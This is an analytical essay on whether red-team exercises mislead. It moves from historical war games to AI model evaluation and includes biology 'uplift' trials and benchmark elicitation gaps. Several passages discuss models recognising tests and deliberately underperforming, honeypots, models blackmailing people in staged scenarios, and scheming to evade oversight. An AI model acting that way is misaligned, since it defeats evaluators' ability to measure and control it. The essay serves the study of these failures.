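In Dark Winter, the 28-fold error in the number of cases matters far more than the error in the vaccine stock. The authorities in the script had handed out 10.75 million doses by 14 December, and with a stock of 7 million they would have run out a few days earlier. Because of the error in cases, the projected toll was probably much too high for an attack of that size.

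The conclusion that such an attack would overwhelm the health system still holds after the correction. Even if each case infected only two other people, there would be 45,000 cases by early February, over 300 times as many as in the largest outbreak that Bhatnagar and colleagues reviewed. But this assumes that someone could infect 3,000 people at the start, which the exercise did not test.

Nobody can do a similar calculation for the weapon systems, because GAO reported no case in which testers attacked the same system with and without inside information, or for a week and then for a year. A few such pairs of tests would show how much each rule changes the result. Until then, we can be confident that many of these systems had serious weaknesses, but not about how long a particular enemy would need to exploit them.

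## Which errors carry over to tests of AI models

The term "red team" changed meaning as it passed from the armed forces to computer security and then to AI. Whether AI tests repeat the errors of the older exercises depends on whether the testers work under the same conditions.

### How the term reached AI

In the war game that the Prussian army adopted in the early nineteenth century, blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). By the 1960s the American military was using "red team" for people who modelled the behaviour of a particular opponent, the Soviet Union (*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024).

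In the 1980s the NSA set up red teams to look for weaknesses in classified systems. These teams needed to know less about an enemy's aims, because a break-in looks much the same whoever orders it, but they still faced a defender. Khlaaf and West (2025) point out in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that a cybersecurity red-team exercise tests whether an organisation can detect an attack and respond to it.

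*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red-teaming for AI and included among its open questions what the history of such exercises could teach. Majumdar and colleagues recall that few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The term spread quickly after that. In 2023, over 2,000 volunteers at the hacker conference DEF CON tried to make leading chatbots produce harmful content, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the riskiest models to share their red-team results, but President Trump later rescinded the order.

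Red-teaming an AI model has usually meant provoking it into saying something it shouldn't. Anthropic, for example, told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". Such a test has no defender who might notice the attack, and it often doesn't imitate any particular attacker. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on red-teaming in cybersecurity. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which a cybersecurity team normally agrees on its targets and rules with the client. Sinha and colleagues consider imitating a realistic adversary the defining feature of red-teaming and find it lacking in AI work.

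Majumdar and colleagues raise a different objection, that AI companies mostly test models they have already built. They describe red-teaming in its older sense as a way to question a plan before anyone carries it out, which might have included asking whether to build the model at all.

### The argument from shared roles

The case for applying the historical record to AI has three steps:

1. The errors came from roles and incentives, that is, from who picked the testers, set the conditions, judged the result and reported it.
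2. AI evaluation has the same roles, and people with a stake in the result fill many of them.
3. The same errors can therefore occur in AI evaluation.

The first premise is true of much of the record but not all of it. Critics of the official estimates helped choose Team B, and the staff who had developed the concepts in Millennium Challenge oversaw its control group. But a software fault also distorted Millennium Challenge, and the CIA underestimated Soviet missile numbers through the 1960s without any outside panel. Honest people make such mistakes, so having someone else choose the testers would not prevent them.

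The evidence for the second premise is stronger. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely control what gets assessed, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. They work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from more independence, but other sources agree. CSET observes that a company's own predictions about its model's effects determine who joins the red team and which scenarios the team tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 25 per cent on having outsiders replicate its tests, because the developer promised to work with outsiders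 only if it considered this necessary.

However, the roles are less concentrated than they were. OpenAI says it has supported pre-release tests by outside teams since GPT-4, and that these teams use their own methods. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic reports in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that by 15 October it had begun giving this access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models and will publish its own results. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fall short of the promise.

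Better access does not change who chooses the evaluator, and new laws may not either. Illinois will require large developers to have yearly outside audits from 2028, but the developers will hire the auditors. California will certify independent evaluators but will not require developers to use them.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because people who could bias a test don't always do so. Each kind of error depends on a different condition, and AI testing meets some of these conditions more fully than others.

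### Six mechanisms

| Mechanism | Direction of error | Condition it needs | Does AI testing meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected panel | Either, depending on the members' views | Someone with a stake in the answer picks the testers | Yes, in most outside tests |
| Unfalsifiable inference | Mostly overstatement | Analysts explain away every reassuring result | Sometimes, because a model may really hide what it can do |
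| Scripting | Either | Organisers can fix the outcome | Rarely if a program marks the result; more easily in staged tests of behaviour |
| Scenario assumption | Either | Organisers supply part of the threat | Yes, in every test of misuse |
| Rule of testing | Understatement, unless the rule helps the testers | Testers face limits that attackers do not | Yes, often |
| Reporting | Either | Someone with a stake controls what readers see | Partly; it depends on the company and the contract |

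The choice of testers can raise suspicions of bias in either direction. A developer may prefer evaluators who are easy to work with, while critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear an AI catastrophe, as Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. The testers' views matter much less when others can check the evidence, such as a log of a model taking over a server, than when the testers judge the overall risk to be "low".

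Unfalsifiable inference is harder to avoid, because evaluators have good reason to distrust reassuring results. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. They also argue that "honeypots", which tempt a model to misbehave when nobody seems to be watching, can expose a misaligned model but can never provide robust evidence that a model is aligned.

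Good behaviour in a honeypot should lower the estimate of the danger at least slightly, unless a misaligned model would be certain to recognise the test. Always dismissing good behaviour would repeat Team B's argument about submarine detection, in which finding nothing never counted against the threat. Testers can investigate how likely a model is to recognise the test, for instance by counting how often models remark that they seem to be in one, whereas Team B offered nothing comparable for anyone to check.

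Scripting is difficult in a capability test because nobody can order a model to solve a problem beyond its ability. It is easier in tests of what a model is inclined to do. If researchers keep adjusting a story until the model blackmails someone, the result may be weak evidence about the model, because a harmless one might have done the same under that pressure. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues could still write that misaligned models posed little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was not staged, so the objection about artificial scenarios no longer applies to all the evidence.

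Limits on testers are common, and most of them lead tests to understate the threat. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

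But some evaluators have advantages that attackers lack. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators may be able to use a version of the model without safety training, or train it further on dangerous tasks. These advantages resemble the inside information that GAO's weapon testers received. Success with them overstates what an ordinary customer could do, though not what a state that stole the model could do.

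Control over what evaluators could publish was still under negotiation in October 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control. Both companies feared losing trade secrets. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but keeps the right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it usually removes only secret details and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts.

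The companies have a legitimate reason to protect secrets, but another person told Reuters that those secrets can overlap with the evidence about a model's risk. A reader can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contained such evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* addresses this by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The public version of Millennium Challenge's results included no such statement from Van Riper.

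### Where the comparison fails

In most military exercises, someone stands in for the enemy. Van Riper, a retired American marine, had to guess how a Gulf commander would fight. AI evaluators can test the model itself, which removes a large source of error about capability. They can also run a test hundreds of times, whereas Joint Forces Command could afford its full exercise only once. If a model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, evaluators can rule out a fluke.

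Repeating a test doesn't correct an error that every run shares. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), benchmark scores reflect quirks of the test environment as well as a model's ability. A model can learn to do well on the test without gaining the skill, or fail for an incidental reason. A broken tool that stops a model in one run will probably stop it in every run. Similarly, a model that recognises every honeypot will pass them all.

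In tests of human misuse, a volunteer, a specialist or a written scenario still has to stand in for the terrorist, as Dark Winter's script did for its attackers. The comparison with historical exercises is therefore closest for biological and other misuse by people, and weaker for what a model does by itself.

AI models also change much faster than Soviet missile forces did. Developers replace them within months, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one version should not carry over to the next without a new review. Evaluators may also test a model too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in earlier access, but its point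 about timing is correct. Rapid replacement does let evaluators check their predictions about the next model's abilities within the year, whereas Team B's forecasts took a decade to check.

The historical cases are also a biased sample. Writers remember Team B and Millennium Challenge because they went wrong, and Desert Crossing because a disaster seemed to prove it right. They rarely write about war games that gave roughly correct answers to dull questions. Finding out how often exercises mislead would require picking them at random from the archives and comparing each with what later became known. GAO's review of weapon tests comes closer to a fair sample because it covered many programmes, but it counted how often testers broke in, not how often their conclusions were wrong. The famous cases show that these errors happen and how large they can get, but they don't provide a failure rate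 that can be applied to an AI evaluation.

### Borrowed words from safety engineering

AI testing takes some of its vocabulary from military exercises and some from other fields. Developers write "safety cases", for example, a term from industries such as nuclear power, where it means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Khlaaf and West accuse developers of using such terms without adopting the discipline that goes with them.

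Their central objection is that AI companies' risk thresholds are too vague. In safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then show that a system stays within that limit. At the strictest level in one common scheme, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies instead promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as one or how unlikely it must be. Khlaaf and West also think AI companies' "red-teaming" is closer to stress-testing, in which engineers feed a system unusual inputs to see when it fails.

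In a milder criticism, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases focus on the moment of release and treat a model as safe because testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test engines too, but their confidence also comes from careful decisions throughout the design.

The best reply is that engineers can calculate failure rates because their parts have a defined job, a long history of use and accidents that have been investigated. A general-purpose model has no single job, and there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a rate. A company that promised a risk below 0.01 per cent would sound rigorous but would have made the number up. According to Sinha and colleagues, who disagree, some researchers have a similar worry about red-teaming, that cybersecurity's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field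 that is changing quickly.

This argument answers the demand for numbers, at least for general-purpose models. It is less convincing for the military systems that Khlaaf and West mainly discuss, because a targeting aid has a defined task. It also doesn't excuse vague claims, because defining a term doesn't require accident statistics.

An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows how many problems ordinary engineering discipline can find. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because this would require awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers, each working about one day a week for three months, found that the safety case never defined "severe harm". They also could not tell whether "internal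 deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The reviewers also disputed that a model would need great stealth to cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. The damage from CrowdStrike's update exceeded the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but Knight's loss did not. Both were accidents and involved no concealment. They show that one change can cause enormous damage if it gets past ordinary checks, but not that a scheming model could do the same.

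The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests, without which they could not have found these problems. They also wanted the safety case to state what observation would invalidate it, because the argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities and DeepMind was working to improve some of them.

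## Test scores and real-world harm: the biology studies

In biology, researchers have partly checked whether a model's test scores predict what people can do with it. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities, according to METR. Two studies published in 2026 tested whether models of about that generation help beginners. In one, beginners with AI did far better on computer-based tasks than beginners with only the internet, but in the other, a laboratory study, the two groups did about equally badly.

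### From a score to a harm

A biology exam is only a proxy for an attack. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of an AI evaluation what scientists ask of any paper: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does that support? An exam measures how often a model correctly answers questions that experts wrote. To conclude from a high score that the model makes a biological attack more likely, an evaluator has to accept five further claims:

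1. The model gives equally good advice when a beginner describes a problem in vague or mistaken terms.
2. The beginner asks for the right things and notices when an answer is wrong.
3. The beginner can carry out the advice by hand.
4. Success at separate tasks adds up to a complete project, which includes obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory unnoticed.
5. Lack of this ability is the main thing stopping somebody who wants to cause mass harm.

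An exam tests none of these. The computer-based study tested the first two for work on a screen, and the laboratory trial also tested the third. No ethical experiment can test the last two completely, so evaluators must rely on judgement.

A hypothetical example shows how improvement at one step affects the chance of completing them all. Suppose a beginner has a 5 per cent chance of working out a correct plan and, given a correct plan, a 10 per cent chance of carrying it out. The chance of doing both is 0.5 per cent. If a model raises the first figure to 17 per cent and leaves the second unchanged, the chance of doing both rises to 1.7 per cent. The risk more than triples, although over 98 per cent of beginners still fail. In practice the increase would probably be smaller, because people who need a model to work out the plan are likely to be worse at carrying it out than people who work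 it out themselves.

### Computer-based tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Ten of them, who had no science background, answered written questions, alternating between problems with AI and problems without it. The other 47, who could program, worked on longer coding tasks, each with either AI or only the internet.

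The paper's headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is closer to three and a half times, so 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio. Odds compare the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong, so 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19 and 17 per cent is odds of about 1 to 5. The gain is large by either measure, but novices with AI still got about five answers in six wrong.

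Novices with AI nevertheless beat experts on three of the four exams for which the researchers had expert scores. On a virology exam, novices scored 5 per cent without AI and 28 per cent with it, while experts without AI scored 22 per cent. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had what the paper calls "ample time", so the result doesn't prove that a novice with AI is generally as good as a virologist.

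AI gave no advantage on one set of tasks. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper the tasks depended on, and the group without AI scored 58 per cent while the group with it scored 53 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants therefore only had to read the right source, not find it. If they are right, a model helps someone who already has the key paper much less than someone who doesn't. But the evidence for this explanation is thin, because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for these tasks and some models refused to help with them.

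Models working alone often did better than the people using them. On a molecular biology exam, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, while novices who could consult several models scored 25 per cent. The second claim in the chain was therefore already failing on computer-based tasks, before any lab work.

In a company's own earlier test, participants had also scored higher with access to its models. According to a table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), access to Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 2.53, and access to the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.70. Zhang and colleagues describe the company's trials as being about acquiring biological weapons. The novices in the laboratory trial also had access to both models.

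### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial, which the research non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' filters against dangerous biology questions were off. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

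Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a safer virus used in place of a dangerous one. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions or teacher. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

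| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference in growing cells came closest to statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, of whom 80 per cent succeeded with AI and 63 per cent without. This comparison is less reliable than the one covering everybody, because the people who drop out may differ between the groups, and random assignment no longer corrects for that. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

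So few people finished the core tasks that Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They chose this analysis after the trial, which gave them more freedom than a plan registered beforehand would have. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical further task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helps somewhat, but it may make no difference or slightly lower the success rate.

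That estimate is easy to confuse with the result for the core tasks, where the observed ratio is 0.79, slightly favouring the internet. The interval for that ratio is 0.24 to 2.62, and the two results share the same upper end by coincidence. The statistical model puts the core-task ratio at 1.32 because it treats the gains on individual tasks as evidence that the shortfall of one person was bad luck. This is a sensible way to use thin data, provided the tasks are alike.

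The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, which had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. AI companies had an interest in a reassuring result, but the researchers had registered their main measure and the judges worked blind, so a funder would have had little opportunity to influence the outcome.

### What "no significant effect" rules out

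A trial's statistical power is its chance of producing a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial that 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given the trial 90 per cent power. Because so few people finished, they calculated afterwards that the trial had only 36 per cent power to detect an odds ratio of 2, and 73 per cent to detect an odds ratio of 3.

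An odds ratio of 2 would have raised completion from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. The trial would have missed an increase of that size almost two times in three.

A non-significant result had a 64 per cent chance of occurring if AI doubled the odds, and about a 95 per cent chance if AI had no effect. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.67, so someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling from 50 to 40 per cent.

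The counts are more informative than the verdict of "not significant". Nine people finished, four of them from the AI group. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, about six of the nine should have come from that group. The observed result is about 0.4 times as likely if AI doubled the odds as if it had no effect, so someone who began by considering those two possibilities equally likely would now give the doubling about a 30 per cent chance. For a tripling, the ratio is about 0.16 and the chance falls from 50 per cent to 14. The trial is fairly strong evidence against a large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one, which is also how Active Site describes it.

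A new trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as the first, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from this low starting point.

### Smaller trials

Low statistical power is common in this field. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten of the laboratory's employees, none of whom had ever worked in a biology laboratory, to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed the procedure. After a second attempt the totals were four and three, and tests confirmed the protein for three people with ChatGPT and two without.

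Even if ChatGPT made no difference, its group would lead by at least one person about half the time by chance. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues wrote that their study lacked the power for statistically significant results. Los Alamos National Laboratory described the findings more confidently in a newsletter, saying that they "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".

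In the Los Alamos pilot, most people without AI eventually finished, which left little room for AI to improve on them. Almost nobody finished in Active Site's larger trial, so one or two lucky people could swing the result. AI's effect is easiest to detect with a task that about half the comparison group can do, although such a task may resemble the real threat less.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop pursuing statistical significance in such studies and instead record in detail where people go wrong and how AI changes what they do. They noticed, for example, that an early version of the assistant kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. Developers can use observations like this to explain failures and act on them, but governments can't use them to measure how much the danger has grown. Measuring that requires larger groups.

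Earlier studies of written plans had also reported no significant effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an OpenAI study of 100 people using GPT-4 and a RAND exercise that compared attack plans made with and without AI by 15 red teams. Several null results from small studies don't prove that AI has no effect, since each study could have missed the same moderate gain. Analysts would have to combine the data to check for one, which is harder because the studies used different tasks and models.

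### What forecasters expected

Before the laboratory results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Thirty were superforecasters, meaning people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, reported the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

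| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other groups | Between the other groups |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the completion rate, from 12 per cent in the internet group to 27 per cent in the AI group. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2 to 13 per cent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the error in the AI forecast. The forecast for the internet group could still be right.

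Virologists know the work best, but their forecasts of how many beginners would finish were the furthest off. Their median forecasts also implied the smallest proportional gain from AI, about a third, close to the statistical model's later estimate. Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between groups are noisy. Superforecasters predicted one trial better than the experts did, but a single trial can't establish that they are better calibrated on biology.

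The institute also asked how likely laboratory skill was to lead to disaster. Forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It fell to 0.2 per cent after 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results. Twenty-six of them lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

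A small change makes sense, because the outbreak question also covers laboratory accidents and skilled attackers, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about them. Forecasters reacted almost as mildly when told to suppose that a later trial found 25 per cent of people succeeding with AI and 5 per cent without. They put the risk at 0.7 per cent, apparently because they believed a novice would need much more than laboratory skill to cause an epidemic.

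The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. Some of the later agreement may be due to the trial, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, and agreement reached that way doesn't make the 0.2 per cent estimate more accurate.

### Explanations for the gap

AI helped a lot with on-screen tasks but little with lab work. One explanation is that lab work depends on tacit skill, the know-how that people find hard to put into words and usually learn by practice. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that beginners needed to see the work done.

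The results for individual tasks only partly fit this explanation. Experts had expected growing cells to depend heavily on tacit skill, but over half of the people without AI taught themselves to do it, and AI seemed to help most with this task. AI helped least with assembling DNA, where an important part of the work is choosing the right materials on a computer.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They point to the thousands of students, some still at school, who enter a yearly competition to engineer organisms. Those students are evidence that the basic skills can be learned, but many of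 them have teachers and colleagues. The trial's participants had neither, and fewer than one in five produced the virus.

Another explanation is that people used the models badly. In the trial, 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. In the computer-based study, models did better without their human partners, which also supports this explanation. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were not significantly better at growing cells. This finding has the same weakness as the main result. The odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavy use may have helped a good deal.

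The models may also have given wrong advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, concentrating on the DNA task. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis had counted 56 of those as choosing correctly. But many had requested a mix of right and wrong items, and then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 33 used the right materials, 29 of these also used the right method, and 12 succeeded.

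The recount makes the hands-on work look easier. Twelve successes among 56 people is 21 per cent, while 12 among 29 is 41 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues call the 41 per cent an upper estimate, because the people who chose wrongly might have failed the hands-on work anyway.

Their figures cover only the AI group, so the recount doesn't show that AI's advice was worse than what people found for themselves. People without AI had to make the same choice and completed the task slightly more often. But the recount does show that many participants failed before manual skill could matter, which weakens the case that tacit skill is the whole explanation.

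All three explanations can be true at once. Better models would fix wrong advice, and practice would fix poor use of the models, but neither would help much if the main obstacle were a lack of tacit skill.

### Could trials understate the danger?

In an essay published by METR, one of the trial's authors warns that a trial may understate what happens outside the laboratory. A trial measures what its participants can do with a model, and many of them may be slow to learn. Other companies may also need months to build tools that make the model more useful, and a trial conducted when the model is released would miss their effect. Hong and colleagues likewise caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

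Participants also could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks, all of which an attacker could do. Researchers report the average effect, but a few unusually able users could matter more. Hong and colleagues found no group of people whom AI helped more than others, but they could check this only for growing cells, the one later task that enough people completed.

Some features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and the materials. It simplified some tasks and didn't require participants to combine them into a single project. The models answered without their usual biology filters. The share of novices who could make a dangerous virus under the same time limits would therefore be lower than the trial's completion rate of about 6 per cent.

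Both groups had most of these advantages, so their effect on the success rate is clearer than their effect on the difference AI makes. A model might be more helpful to someone who must also find equipment, or that person might fail however good the advice was. METR's essay says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect, and calls for future studies of the question. Testers could, for instance, give one group several weeks of practice with AI before the trial and see how much more AI helps that group.

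The trial also covered only one kind of attacker, an isolated beginner. Teams of trained biologists need less help and could do more with it. According to METR's essay, trials with experts are likely to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

### How long the result holds

Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and its participants had two of them only for the last weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and that they handle badly worded questions better. These researchers have a position to defend, since SecureBio staff also worked on the computer-based study and had argued nine days earlier that lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection. But other experts can check the models' advice, and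 the reported improvement is what one would expect from better models.

A rough calculation shows how much the trial's results might have changed with better advice. If all 60 people who requested materials for the DNA task had used the right ones, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed it instead of 12. That would be 32 per cent of the AI group, compared with 18 per cent of the people without AI. This estimate is optimistic, because those who chose correctly were probably more able than the rest. Even if completion of all three core tasks also doubled, to about 10 per cent, a trial of the same size would more likely than not fail to find a significant difference. A second null result in 2026 would therefore not prove that better models had made no difference.

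After seeing the 2025 results, forecasters expected 7 per cent of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis appeared, and some might now predict higher figures.

The trial's results for beginners who had only the internet should stay useful longer than its finding about AI. How well such beginners do had been a major point of disagreement, and the answer won't change each time a company releases a model. Later researchers can use these results as a baseline if they use the same tasks. The finding about AI was already out of date for the newest models when the paper appeared in February 2026, and by the end of that year it could support only a weak presumption about them.

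Companies' own tests have not yet filled this gap. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection described a trial in which twenty novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, ten using its new model, Beam, and ten using a rival, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, so the trial didn't measure manual skill, troubleshooting or access to materials. Because both groups had AI, the trial can indicate whether Beam is more helpful than Kimi K3, but not how much either model helps compared with using the internet alone. Reflection was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

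Laboratory trials are slow but not especially expensive. Active Site's took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology exams. METR's essay proposes running a trial about every six months on several models together and using the results to check the cheaper exams that companies run in between. This only works if companies can tighten a model's safeguards when a later trial reveals a danger. They can't do this once they have released a model for anyone to download, so for those models the evidence has to come before release.

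## Capability that a test fails to bring out

Novices in the biology studies often got less out of a model than it could provide, and the same can happen to professional testers. The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model does in a test and how well it would do with the best available prompts, tools, training and computing budget.

### Four reasons for a failure

A model may fail a dangerous task in a test because it can't do the task, because the testers elicited its abilities badly, or because it refused. The task may also have been a poor proxy for the harm.

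| Why the model failed | Typical sign | How testers can check |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the capability | Wrong answers however testers ask | See whether more attempts, tools and computing still make no difference |
| Elicitation gap | Work that breaks off or fails for an incidental reason | Improve the settings and see whether the score rises |
| Refusal | The model declines or stays vague | Test a version without safeguards |
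| Poor proxy task | Failure at a step an attacker could skip | Ask specialists about other routes to the harm |

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures refusal and capability separately, by how often a model answers dangerous questions and how accurately it answers harmless ones, then multiplies the two results. A model that answers 10 per cent of dangerous questions and gets 80 per cent of harmless ones right would score 8 per cent. Removing its safeguards could raise the score to almost 80 per cent without teaching the model anything new. The paper acknowledges that this method may overestimate the danger, because models may be worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

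### What moves a score

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. Changing how the models were prompted moved every model's score, by a median of 7 percentage points and by as much as 40. The largest changes came from mistakes in the test software, which can make a capable model look incapable unless someone reads its output. One benchmark cut off a model's output at the first line break, so Qwen3.6, which writes out its reasoning first, never reached an answer. Letting it finish and marking only the answer raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. On another test, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.3 to 81.4 per cent when the auditors raised a limit on the length of its output.

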